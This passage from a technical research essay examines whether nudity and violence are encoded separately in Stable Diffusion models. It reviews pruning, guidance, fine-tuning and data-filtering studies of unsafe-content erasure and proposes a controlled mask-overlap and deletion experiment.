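| 1 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.83 |

A mask from a single starting point is nearly useless. Even with 20 starting points, the parachute mask overlapped with its final version less than the masks for some unrelated concepts overlapped with each other (up to 0.71).

The mask from 60 points contains only six modules, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. The three orders gave overlaps of 0.67, 0.83 and 1. An overlap of 0.83 means that one of the six modules was missing, and 0.67 means that either two were missing or the mask had three extra ones.

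The test also makes agreement easier as the number of points grows. The 50 points are all among the 60, so both masks come largely from the same data, and with 60 points the overlap would be 1 by definition. Comparing two separate groups of 30 would be fairer, and they would probably agree less than the 0.75 in the table. The prompt never changed, so we don't know how much the mask depends on its wording.

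### From single images to categories

None of these studies reports localising nudity twice, so it is unclear how far their results apply to it. The most direct link is the method, because if ConceptPrune's rule responds to large weights and incidental details of the input when the target is a photograph, it will do so for nudity too.

Removing a memorised photograph is different from removing a concept. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that a model should still be able to draw cars after losing a memorised picture of one, but not after losing the concept. They also found that ESD, which removes much of the nudity from Stable Diffusion, did not reliably remove memorised images. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in about two-thirds of attempts after ConceptPrune, but recovered no memorised images after pruning.

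Most of the triggers in their experiment also didn't correspond to any meaningful text, whereas a calibration set contains ordinary phrases with related meanings, such as "a naked man" and "a nude woman". Masks for such phrases may agree much better than masks for 100 embeddings from all over the embedding space.

A defender of localisation can also reply that a category mask averages over many prompts. Suppose nudity raises neuron A by 1 and neuron B by 0.8, and the other content of each prompt adds a random amount to each neuron, with a standard deviation of 2. A outranks B only 53% of the time on one prompt, but 76% of the time when averaged over 100 prompts and 92% over 400. Averaging can therefore decide which of the two enters the mask when both are near the cut-off. CeFlune's figures show the same kind of improvement from averaging over noise instead of prompts.

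I find this reply partly convincing, but averaging strengthens everything the prompts have in common, not only the concept.

The ten sets of memorised prompts gave similar masks even though the sets depicted different images, so a mask can be repeatable without being specific to what the prompts depict. ConceptPrune uses matched reference prompts, which should remove some of the general-purpose weights, but the test it uses to exclude them is weak. A stable nudity mask would therefore be evidence of separate neurons only if it also differed from masks for other pictures of people.

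Averaging also works better for nudity than for violence, because nudity prompts have more in common. A violence mask could change with the proportions of blood, guns and fights in the calibration set, however many prompts the set contained.

In NeMo's results, targets that varied more involved more neurons. Verbatim copies, which hardly vary, needed a median of 4 neurons, and template copies needed a median of 21. About a third of the template prompts needed 50 or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the extra variation in the pictures spreads the memorisation over more neurons. Nudity varies far more than any template, and violence varies more still. If the pattern continues, both masks will be large, and the violence mask will probably be harder to reproduce.

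## Does changing one category leave the other unchanged?

Unstable masks would matter less if suppressing nudity left violent pictures unchanged. That result would be some evidence that the model separates the two concepts, even if a second search would have picked different weights. ConceptPrune cut nudity by 94%, but the study did not count violent pictures before and after pruning.

The studies that report on both violence and nudity changed the guidance during generation, all the attention layers at once, or the training images, rather than individual neurons. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged, so it can show whether the model's outputs for one concept can change without affecting the other, but not which weights produce either concept. Retraining changes so many weights that an effect on the second concept could come from almost any of them.

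### Steering away from one category

Xiang, Hong and colleagues ran the most complete comparison in *When Safety Collides* (2026). They used Safe Latent Diffusion, which pushes each denoising step away from a list of unwanted words, and tried lists for different categories on the same 500 sexual prompts and 500 violence prompts. NudeNet checked the pictures from the sexual prompts, and Q16 checked those from the violence prompts. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures that each detector flagged.

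| Category steered away from | Sexual prompts (NudeNet) | Violence prompts (Q16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Matched guidance works far better than mismatched guidance in both columns. Steering away from sexual content removed nearly all of the nudity, compared with only about an eighth when steering away from violence.

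The spillover in the other direction is much larger, since steering away from sexual content halved the number of flagged pictures for violence prompts. This doesn't establish that violence depends on nudity more than nudity depends on violence, because steering away from illegal activity lowered the number even further, and steering away from hate lowered it too. Q16 seems to flag fewer pictures from violence prompts whichever of these lists is used. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts, so making a picture less grim doesn't by itself change NudeNet's result.

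The experiment also lacks a control using a harmless concept. Steering away from "furniture" at the same strength would show how much of the fall comes from strong steering in general. There are also no NudeNet results for the violence prompts, which might have shown whether some of the pictures from those prompts contained nudity that the sexual guidance removed.

Xiang and colleagues report that the pattern holds for other keyword lists, another safeguard and a newer model. The difference between matched and mismatched guidance does hold, but the size of the spillover varies a lot. The next table gives the relative fall in flagged pictures under mismatched guidance, calculated from the rates they report.

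| Setting | Sexual guidance, violence prompts | Violence guidance, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original keyword lists | 50% | 12% |
| Category names only | 34% | 51% |
| Longer keyword lists | 53% | 13% |
| SAFREE instead of Safe Latent Diffusion | 34% | 2% rise |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 33% | 21% |

(SAFREE removes the part of a prompt's embedding that lies in the space spanned by the unwanted words. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer as its denoiser.)

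With only the category name, violence guidance removed half of the nudity, four times as much as with the original list. The 32.9% rate behind that figure isn't a possible share of exactly 500 pictures, so the sample for that run may have differed slightly. The asymmetry between the two concepts also reversed, although the network was the same. Before the spillover can be used to measure how much of the network the two concepts share, its heavy dependence on the wording has to be explained.

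#### Why combined guidance is weaker

Steering away from all seven categories left nudity in 48.8% of the pictures, against 3.2% for sexual guidance alone. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel. For each category, the guidance direction is the difference between two predictions by the same denoiser:

g = ε(z, category words) − ε(z, no words)

Here z is the noisy latent and ε is the predicted noise. Adding the directions for two categories preserves both if they are perpendicular, but weakens both if they point partly in opposite directions.

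The mix of keywords in the combined list may be a simpler explanation for much of the effect. Only two of the twenty keywords, "sexual" and "nudity", are plainly about sex, while about half concern violence or cruelty. Guidance from this list should point mostly away from violence, and the list did work fairly well on violence prompts.

The team's remedy is to choose one category at each denoising step. It compares the prompt's own guidance, g_p, with the guidance for each category and picks the category with the highest cosine similarity:

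cos θ = (g · g_p) / (‖g‖ ‖g_p‖)

On the I2P prompts, this method produced 61% fewer flagged pictures in the sexual category than ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion, and 14% fewer in the violence category. The reduction was smaller for violence because the combined list already covered it.

The team also plots the categories' directions, and some of the arrows oppose each other, possibly because of how the plots were made. They use principal component analysis to reduce the directions to three dimensions, which normally involves subtracting the average first. The resulting directions must add up to zero, so some have to oppose others even if all the originals were similar. Another of the team's plots suggests that the categories have something in common. During sexual prompts, the new method lowered the prompt's similarity to every category's direction, including those it wasn't steering away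 from.

#### Separate guidance directions don't require separate neurons

Even if the directions for nudity and violence were exactly perpendicular, so that the wrong guidance had no effect, we couldn't infer that the concepts use different neurons. The vector g describes a change in the denoiser's output, and the same weights compute both predictions.

In the two-neuron layer from earlier, the concepts shared both neurons but had perpendicular directions. If that layer passes its activations straight to the output, the guidance directions are also perpendicular. Conversely, concepts that share no neurons can have identical guidance directions. This happens if neuron 1 responds only to nudity, neuron 2 responds only to violence, and both connect only to the same output, each with a weight of 1.

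The results do rule out the stronger possibility that Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents nudity and violence as one "unsafe" feature. If it did, guidance for either should have worked about equally well on both. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting a language model's weights for one kind of harm usually reduced other kinds as well. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an equivalent shared mechanism, violence guidance does not reliably affect it when the prompt asks for sex.

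### Erasing one kind of violence

Spillover between violence and nudity is easier to judge when compared with spillover within violence. Chen and colleagues measured spillover within violence using single-word negative prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged. The table shows the full results for violence, with the negative prompt at the top of each column. Each figure is the erasure proportion, the share of the original model's unsafe pictures that disappeared.

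| Prompts about | "violence" | "fight" | "corpse" | "weapons" | "blood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 100% | 60% | 20% | 13% | 33% |
| Fight | 74% | 42% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corpse | 89% | 68% | 95% | 63% | 74% |
| Weapons | 70% | 40% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Blood | 39% | 6% | 22% | 17% | 56% |

The categories affected each other unequally. "Weapons" removed 63% of the unsafe pictures for corpse prompts, but "corpse" removed only 5% of those for weapons prompts. Any violent word easily disrupted corpse pictures, much as every list affected the violence prompts in the guidance experiment. Blood was hard to remove even with its own word.

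Targeting one violence word removed an average of 35% of the unsafe pictures for prompts about a different violence word. The corresponding average was 50% for the four nudity words and 35% for the five horror words. The horror results were just as uneven. Targeting "human flesh" removed every unsafe picture for prompts about horror, while targeting "horror" removed only 5% of those for prompts about human flesh.

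A negative prompt for "weapons" had no effect on "fight", though both are violence, whereas Xiang and colleagues' sexual guidance removed 50% of the flagged violence pictures. This doesn't establish that sexual content is at least as close to violence as one kind of violence is to another, because the guidance was much stronger than a negative prompt and Q16 responds to more than violence. But the comparison does show that partial spillover is poor evidence that two concepts are the same, and that a lack of spillover is poor evidence that they belong to different themes.

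Chen and colleagues didn't test whether erasing one theme affects the other. The erasure proportion counts only pictures of the theme the method targets, so their results don't show how many nude pictures remain after erasing violence.

#### When the weights do change

The same benchmark includes methods that retrain or edit the model, each applied once to nudity and once to violence. Besides ESD and UCE, the table covers AC, which retrains the denoiser towards safe images; SalUn, which uses unsafe images to find sensitive weights and retrains them; and AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts. The first two columns give the erasure proportion on I2P, and the others give the CLIP score on 10,000 ordinary captions.

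| Method | Nudity removed | Violence removed | CLIP score, nudity erased | CLIP score, violence erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% | 25.34 | 24.59 |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 26.03 | 25.63 |
| AC | 47% | 79% | 26.05 | 25.77 |
| SalUn | 81% | 76% | 25.54 | 25.09 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% | 24.13 | 20.62 |

ESD's difficulty removing violence is evidently specific to that method. The other methods removed most of it, so changing the model can suppress violence even though the concept is loosely defined.

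Erasing violence did more damage to ordinary pictures than erasing nudity in all five rows, and in seven of the nine such methods the team tested. Most of the differences are small. We would expect them if violence shared more of its weights with everyday content, but the keywords could also be responsible. "Fight" and "weapons" cover a lot of sport, history and fantasy that isn't especially violent, so suppressing them may also remove harmless pictures.

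Chen and colleagues used SalUn to erase both nudity and violence, so it must have selected a set of sensitive weights for each theme in the same denoiser. Comparing the two sets would come close to testing whether the themes are encoded separately, but the paper doesn't report how much they overlap. Its settings give a mask threshold of 0.5. If that means half of the weights are selected, two unrelated masks would have a Jaccard overlap of about 1/3 by chance.

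The benchmark also shows that erasing nudity can suppress non-sexual parts of the body. For each method, Chen and colleagues subtracted the erasure proportion for feet, armpits and bellies from that for breasts, buttocks and genitalia. A method aimed at sexual nudity should have a positive difference. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 12 points, but SalUn scored −6 because it suppressed the innocuous parts more than the sexual ones. The team suggests that training on unsafe pictures led the model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

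If suppressing nudity also weakens a model's ability to draw people, the model will probably draw fewer fights too, or draw them less well. Someone who then counted violent pictures might mistake a drop for evidence that nudity and violence share weights.

### Training on nudity and testing on violence

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest case of spillover after a change to the weights. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts about nudity and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about counting, colours and object positions. None of the prompts was chosen for violence, but after training, Q16 flagged far fewer of the pictures generated from I2P's violence prompts.

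The method uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generates 16 pictures, and a separate CLIP-style network scores them. Training then makes the pictures that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score r is normally the similarity between the picture's embedding z_I and the prompt's embedding z_T. If the prompt is unsafe, the method first moves z_T in a "safe" direction v:

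r = z_I · normalise(z_T + 0.5v)

The denoiser still receives the original prompt, so it gradually learns to produce pictures that fit the altered description when prompted for nudity. The direction v, described earlier, points from a set of unsafe phrases towards a set of safe ones. A second version of the method uses only the unsafe phrases. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 flagged for each category of I2P prompts.

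| Prompt category | Unmodified model | Safe and unsafe phrases | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 33.4 |

Training that reduced nudity also lowered the violence rate by 63%. We would expect this if the two categories share parameters, because changing weights to reduce nudity would also affect violence.

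The safe phrases offer another explanation. There are only five, and they include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The prompts were about nudity, but the reward may have favoured non-violent pictures directly. (CLIP-style encoders often handle negation badly, so the phrase about gore and weapons may have had less effect than its wording suggests, or even the wrong one.)

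The version without safe phrases is a useful control because its three unsafe phrases are all about sex and nudity. Its violence rate still fell from 46.3% to 32.0%, so the wording of the safe phrases can't be the only reason violence falls. But this version removed more nudity than the full method, leaving 15 exposed body parts on I2P by NudeNet's count, compared with 31. If violence fell simply because it shares weights with nudity, this version should also have reduced violence more than the full method, but the reduction was about half as large.

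#### A change to the whole model

Kumar and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on every attention layer of the denoiser. An adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to the layer's original weights W:

W′z = Wz + B(Az)

The matrix A reduces the input z to four numbers, and B turns these into a change in the output. Although the adapters have only 2.4 million parameters, under 0.3% of the model, the product BA generally alters every entry of W a little, so the change isn't localised the way a pruning mask is.

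The adapter affects a violence prompt whenever Az isn't zero for that prompt. This can easily happen because "a naked man" and "a stabbed man" both produce inputs that reflect a man, so an adapter trained on the first may respond to that part of the second. This spillover could occur even if nudity and violence had entirely separate neurons before training.

Other measurements also suggest a broad change. FID on 3,000 ordinary captions rose from 37.4 to 52.3. Accuracy on a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions improved from 42.1% to 47.8%, which is unsurprising because the team trained on similar prompts. The scoring network, HPSv2, predicts which pictures people prefer. Training towards such preferences might make pictures brighter and more pleasant in general, so Q16 would flag fewer of them.

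Training with the same reward on the harmless prompts alone would test this. If the violence rate still fell, the drop would have little to do with nudity. The team does not report running this test.

### Changing what the model learns from

The most fundamental intervention is to change the training images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image model from scratch under seven conditions, varying the number of images and the share that were unsafe. They labelled the images with the safety classifier LlavaGuard, using nine categories that include violence, sexual content, nudity and weapons. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 per category.

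At a scale of about 8 million training images, the share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. A model trained on 96,000 unsafe images among 8 million produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, while one trained on the same 96,000 among 1 million did so 26.2% of the time.

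The top row is the most relevant to the case for separate neurons. Friedrich and colleagues had removed every image that LlavaGuard considered unsafe, and the model still produced unsafe pictures. The rate was only about 1% for safe prompts, so it must have been about 18% for adversarial ones. Mislabelled images don't seem to explain this, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when the team discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged.

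A model that never saw violent pictures can't have learned neurons for violence from them. It must have combined things it learned from harmless pictures, such as people, knives and red liquid, and the weights for those things are also used to generate harmless pictures. The overall rate doesn't distinguish violence from nudity in the remaining unsafe content, and a model that does see violent pictures may still develop specialised neurons for them. But a model evidently doesn't need such neurons to produce unsafe content, and deleting them might leave it able to combine harmless things in this way. Attacks recovered nudity after ConceptPrune's deletions, and the model may have produced it similarly.

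#### Does one category of images affect another?

A direct test would add only violent images to the training set and measure nudity in the outputs, then do the reverse. Friedrich and colleagues instead duplicated equal numbers of images from all nine unsafe categories to raise the unsafe share of the training set to 5% and 9.6%. An increase in nude outputs could therefore come from the extra nudes, the extra violence, or both.

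In the reported results, a category's share of the unsafe training images is a poor guide to its effect. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the 1.2% condition but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs, compared with about 1.5 points for a proportional share. The overall figures fit two possible explanations. The model may have already learned to draw weapons from harmless pictures and needed the extra ones less, or the weapons images may also have contributed to other categories.

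The team also looked for a single unsafe direction in the text encoder's output. Removing that direction from the model trained without unsafe images did not help: 15.6% of outputs were unsafe before and 16.8% after. In *A Single Neuron Works*, by contrast, subtracting one direction from the text embedding removed 92% of Stable Diffusion's nudity, possibly because that direction was specific to nudity, while a general unsafe direction has to cover nine categories. Xiang and colleagues found the same weakness in combined guidance. The models and encoders also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

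Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for safety, lowered the rate to 9.6%, so some of the unsafe output depends on how the encoder represents the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the rest comes from the image-generating network and its ability to combine what it has learned.

Real-world filtering has produced less consistent results. Chen and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers filtered out unsafe images before retraining, with version 1.4. On I2P, nudity fell by 12% and violence by 18%. But across all four of their sets of unsafe prompts, nudity fell by only 4% and violence by 3%, and on one set violence rose by half. The two versions differ in more than their training images, so the filter may not have caused any of these changes.

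Friedrich and colleagues also took the model that had seen no unsafe images and fine-tuned it on a small set of real photographs, all of them safe. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points, so training unrelated to violence or nudity can evidently change that rate substantially. This matters for Kumar and colleagues' experiment, because when training on nudity prompts lowers violence, the change needn't come from anything the two concepts share.

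### What the interventions can decide between

The guidance results are hard to explain if Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a single unsafe feature, and the training-data results are hard to explain if unsafe pictures come only from neurons dedicated to them. Most of the dispute is about the possibilities between these two. Matched guidance would work better than mismatched guidance if the concepts had separate neurons, but also if they had separate directions over the same neurons, or shared most of their weights with a few differences.

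The drop in violence scores when nudity is suppressed also doesn't show whether the two are encoded in separate neurons. It appeared under guidance, which changes no weights, and after fine-tuning with adapters in every attention layer. In both cases the scores come from Q16, and they would also fall if the images had become blander or more cheerful.

The three positions imply different results from deleting a small, known set of neurons or weights. None of these studies deleted such a set for one category and then counted the generated images of violence and of nudity.

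## How to test whether violence and nudity are disjoint

A decisive experiment would compute a nudity mask and a violence mask in the same denoiser, measure their overlap, delete parts of each, and count the nude and violent images generated after each deletion. The best place to start is individual weights in the second feed-forward matrix, where pruning has worked best at removing nudity.

### Four versions of every scene

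The prompts come in sets of four, which differ only in whether the people are naked and whether the scene is violent.

| | Peaceful | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Clothed | Two men talking in a courtyard | Two men fighting with swords in a courtyard |
| Naked | Two naked men talking in a courtyard | Two naked men fighting with swords in a courtyard |

All the prompts describe adults, and the naked fight can resemble a classical battle painting, so the fourth version doesn't call for sexual violence.

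The nudity mask comes from comparing the naked version with the clothed, peaceful one, and the violence mask from comparing the violent version with that same reference, so weights used to draw men or courtyards should mostly be left out of both masks. All four versions have the same number of people and start from the same random noise.

The violent prompts should cover several kinds of violence in equal numbers, and each prompt should have a harmless counterpart. For example, "covered in blood" could go with "covered in mud", and "pointing a gun" with "pointing an umbrella". Researchers can then compute separate masks for blood, weapons and fights, and check whether these overlap with each other more than with the nudity mask. Half of the prompts should describe women and half men, because ConceptPrune's nudity mask had little effect on male genitalia.

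With the fourth version, researchers can also compute one nudity mask from the peaceful scenes and another from the violent ones. If the two masks overlap little, the weights for nudity depend on the scene, and there is no single nudity mask to compare with the violence mask.

The model won't always draw what the prompt describes. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced the target concept in all five trial pictures, yet NudeNet detected no nudity in 25% of the unmodified model's pictures in the main test. Researchers should therefore check the unmodified model's pictures before computing any mask, and drop the whole set of four if one version has failed. If they dropped only the failed picture, the people and settings would no longer match across versions.

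### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose a layer has N weights and each mask selects a fraction p of them at random. A weight has a probability of p² of entering both masks and 2p − p² of entering at least one, so the expected overlap is about

J = p²N / (2p − p²)N = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.005 for masks that cover 1% of the weights and 0.010 for masks that cover 2%.

The formula assumes masks of equal size, so researchers should use the same size for both concepts, whereas Chavhan and colleagues chose the size separately for each concept. Masks that cover 1% and 5% of the weights, for example, could not have an overlap above 0.2.

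Masks for unrelated concepts will overlap more than random ones, because ConceptPrune's rule tends to select large weights whatever the concept. Suppose a row has 1,000 weights, 100 of them are large, and the procedure picks ten of those 100 for each concept. Two unrelated masks will share one weight on average and contain 19 distinct weights in total, an overlap of 0.05. This is ten times the overlap expected if each mask were a random 1% of the row.

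Shuffling the activations gives an estimate of this higher value, called the null. Each neuron has two norms for nudity, one from the reference prompts and one from the target prompts.

1. Keep the violence mask fixed.
2. Within each layer, reassign the nudity norms to random neurons. Keep each neuron's two norms together, and use the same reassignment at every denoising step.
3. Recompute the nudity mask with the real weights, and measure its overlap with the violence mask.
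4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the average.

The shuffle keeps the weights and the range of activity but breaks the link between particular neurons and nudity. If the real overlap is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled overlaps, chance and large weights are unlikely to explain the real overlap.

The null overlap will still be too low if some neurons are very active whatever the prompt. These neurons tend to enter both real masks, but the shuffle moves their high norms to other neurons. A stricter shuffle leaves every reference norm in place and reassigns only the ratio of the target norm to the reference norm. For example, a neuron with a reference norm of 10 and a target norm of 12 has a ratio of 1.2. If the shuffle gave it another neuron's ratio of 0.9, its target norm would become 9 and it might drop out of the mask.

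Another comparison uses harmless changes to the same scenes, such as adding rain. If the nudity mask overlaps with the rain mask as much as with the violence mask, the overlap is not specific to violence.

### How much overlap to expect from the same concept

Two nudity masks computed from different prompts won't match perfectly, so the realistic maximum overlap is below 1. To find it, researchers can split the scenes into two halves, with different people, settings and starting noise, and compute both masks in each half. This gives nudity masks N₁ and N₂ and violence masks V₁ and V₂.

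ceiling = average of J(N₁, N₂) and J(V₁, V₂)

observed overlap = average of J(N₁, V₂) and J(N₂, V₁)

The observed overlap is measured between masks from opposite halves because N₁ and V₁ come from the same courtyards and noise, which could make them more alike. The null should use opposite halves too. If nudity and violence depended on exactly the same weights, the observed overlap would roughly equal the ceiling.

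The normalised overlap shows where the observed value lies between the null and the ceiling:

normalised overlap = (observed − null) / (ceiling − null)

In an invented example with a null of 0.05, a ceiling of 0.60 and an observed overlap of 0.16, the normalised overlap is (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20. The observed overlap is about thirty times what two random masks of 1% would give, but only a fifth of the way from the null to the ceiling.

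If the ceiling were 0.20 instead, the same overlap of 0.16 would give a normalised value of 0.73, and the violence mask would resemble a nudity mask almost as closely as a second nudity mask does. The same overlap could therefore be evidence for or against separate neurons, depending on how repeatable the masks are.

A normalised overlap of 0.20 doesn't mean that the concepts share 20% of their weights. If each mask contains 1,000 weights, overlaps of 0.05 (the null), 0.16 (the observed value) and 0.60 (the ceiling) correspond to 95, 276 and 750 shared weights. Measured in shared weights, the observed value is 28% of the way from the null to the ceiling.

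Reporting the ceiling for each concept separately is also useful, because an average of 0.60 could combine 0.80 for nudity with 0.40 for violence. If the two violence masks agree no better than under the null, the procedure hasn't localised violence, and the comparison should stop there.

All of this has to happen before anyone subtracts one mask from the other, because removing from the nudity mask every weight that also appears in the violence mask makes the two disjoint regardless of how the network encodes the concepts. Subtracting a third set, such as the weights that matter most for ordinary captions, is legitimate, but the null and the ceiling then need the same subtraction.

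Researchers should repeat the calculation for neurons, ranked by how much each concept raises their activity, since the answer may differ from the one for weights.

### Why a mask is not evidence of a causal role

Neither a high score for a weight nor a successful deletion establishes that the model needs that weight to draw nudity. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a model can be easy to change in places where localisation finds little.

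They studied how language models store facts, using a method called Causal Tracing. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the name lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then copies the internal values of a few neighbouring layers from an undamaged run and measures how much of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised name, restored layers) − p(Seattle | noised name)

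A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying one layer at a time.

The tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variation in how well the edits worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. Using both raised the figure only to 94.8%. Erasing a fact, which is closer to removing nudity, gave much the same result. Across all the editing tasks and methods tested, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained.

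Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure was probably between the last layer and the rest, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But because editing works at nearly every layer, success at the chosen layer is no evidence that the fact is stored there.

Hase and colleagues suggest that Causal Tracing does find the layers that carry a fact, but that an edit to a different layer can override what those layers carry. Their experiments used short factual prompts and whole layers of two language models, so the result may not hold for single weights in a denoiser.

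*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that the value of localisation depends on the method. It argues that methods based on a component's effect on the output tend to find the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer. Edits to those parts are fragile, because the fact remains in the model, which can still express it in another form. Editing the parts where the model looks up the fact was more robust. This is a good reason to try several localisation methods, but the argument still relies on editing different sites and comparing the results.

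The same problem arises in diffusion models, where Li and colleagues could often suppress a concept by retraining modules chosen at random.

### Deleting each set of weights

The experiment therefore needs several deletions, each starting from the unmodified model:

- the weights that only the nudity mask contains
- the weights that only the violence mask contains
- the weights that both masks contain
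- a random set matched to each of these

It should also delete each complete mask, to confirm that the localisation works at all.

In the invented example, the two masks share 276 weights, and each has 724 that the other lacks. Deleting 724 weights may do more damage than deleting 276, whatever those weights do, so a fairer comparison would also delete only the 276 highest-scoring weights from each group of 724.

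The random sets should match the number of weights taken from each matrix and the sizes of those weights, as in Orgad and colleagues' control. That control deliberately ignores which neurons the weights belong to, but ConceptPrune's rule tends to select many weights from the same few active neurons. Deleting 300 of the 320 weights that lead out of one neuron nearly silences it, while deleting one weight from each of 300 neurons may change almost nothing. Researchers should add a random set that takes the same number of weights per neuron, but from other neurons with similar activity.

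Another useful control is to delete the weights ranked just below the cut-off, which should have a weaker effect if the scores are meaningful. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the difference between deleting the top weights and deleting the next-ranked ones was small under a mild attack on the model and much larger under a strong one. Li's team similarly found that the gap between the selected and random modules widened under an attack designed to restore the concept. It therefore makes sense to test every pruned model on both adversarial and ordinary prompts for nudity and violence.

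After each deletion, the model generates all four versions of scenes not used to compute the masks, starting from the same noise as before. If deleting nudity removes only nudity, a naked fight should become a clothed fight.

Researchers should also measure image quality on ordinary captions and on subjects close to nudity or violence, such as swimmers, dancers, surgeons and wrestlers. Testing only unrelated subjects can miss nearly all of the damage. In another test, Li and colleagues used ConceptPrune to delete Van Gogh's style. The share of pictures missing the requested style rose from 6.2% in the unmodified model to 39.2% for five other painters, while the share missing a requested unrelated object rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

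#### Projecting out a direction

Deleting weights can't fully distinguish shared parameters from separate directions, because the two concepts use the same neurons in both cases. Projecting out the nudity direction during generation, then counting violent and nude pictures again, can help. This direction is the average activation for the naked versions minus the average for the clothed ones, so the experiment needs no new data. Researchers can then repeat the test with a direction for each kind of violence, and with one for a harmless change such as rain as a control.

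### What each position predicts

| Measurement | Separate neurons | Shared parameters | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised overlap of neurons | Near 0 | High | High |
| Normalised overlap of weights | Near 0 | High | Anywhere from low to high |
| Delete nudity-only weights | Less nudity, same violence | Little effect on either | Both change |
| Delete violence-only weights | Less violence, same nudity | Little effect on either | Both change |
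| Delete weights in both masks | Same effect as a random set | Less of both | Both change |
| Project out nudity | Less nudity, same violence | Less of both | Less nudity, same violence |

"Both change" leaves the direction of change open because, in the two-neuron example, deleting a neuron weakened one concept's signal and added a false signal for the other. A deletion aimed at nudity could therefore make a picture more violent.

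In the weaker form of the separate-neurons position, the concepts share neurons but not weights. If that is right, the neuron overlap should be high and all other results should match the first column.

The results will probably lie between the columns, so researchers should decide in advance what counts as "same violence". Suppose they allow a drop of up to 10 percentage points. With 400 pictures per condition and violence in about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 7 points. A measured drop of 5 points could then be a real drop of 12, which is over the limit. Using the same scenes and noise in both conditions should narrow the margin somewhat.

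The experiment should also include a pair of concepts that the deletions ought not to separate, such as blood and open wounds. If the deletions separate those as cleanly as violence and nudity, a clean separation is weak evidence that violence and nudity use different neurons. Orgad and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own method by trying to delete factual knowledge. Trivia accuracy and harmfulness fell roughly together, so the method doesn't always find a separation.

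### Counting violence and nudity

Q16 is a poor choice for the main measurement because it also flags sexual pictures. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could instead detect specific signs of violence, such as a visible wound or one person striking another. Li and colleagues used one this way to detect apples, dogs and other ordinary objects. Violence is harder to recognise than these objects, so the model's answers need checking against human judgement.

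Suppose a detector flags a share s of the violent pictures and a share f of the non-violent ones. If the true share of violent pictures is t, the detector will flag

r = s·t + f·(1 − t), so t = (r − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.80 and f = 0.14, a fall in flagged pictures from 46% to 30% means the true share has halved, from 48% to 24%, although the flagged share fell by only about a third.

The correction fails if the deletion changes the detector's error rates. Suppose that removing nudity lowers f from 0.14 to 0.04, because the detector had been flagging naked people as violent. The flagged share would drop from 46% to 41% even if the model produced just as many violent pictures as before. Researchers therefore need to estimate s and f again for every pruned model, using pictures that people have rated.

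The raters should not know which deletion produced a picture. They can answer separate questions about whether it shows a person, a naked body, an act of violence, or an injury, and whether the rest of the scene matches the prompt. A deletion that makes people vanish would reduce both nudity and violence, and raters' answers to the question about people would make this detectable. Three raters per picture would allow a majority vote and a measure of disagreement, which will probably be higher for violence. Many of the pictures will be unpleasant, so raters should be free to skip any of them.

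NudeNet is adequate for measuring nudity if researchers fix the threshold in advance. The main measure should include only genitalia, buttocks and female breasts, and researchers should report other body parts separately.

### Repeating the test

The results could depend on how many weights the masks contain, so researchers should test ConceptPrune's full range of mask sizes, from 0.5% to 5% of the weights in each row. At each size, the masks for the two concepts should contain the same number of weights. Orgad and colleagues used the same settings for all the abilities they compared, even though tuning each one separately worked slightly better.

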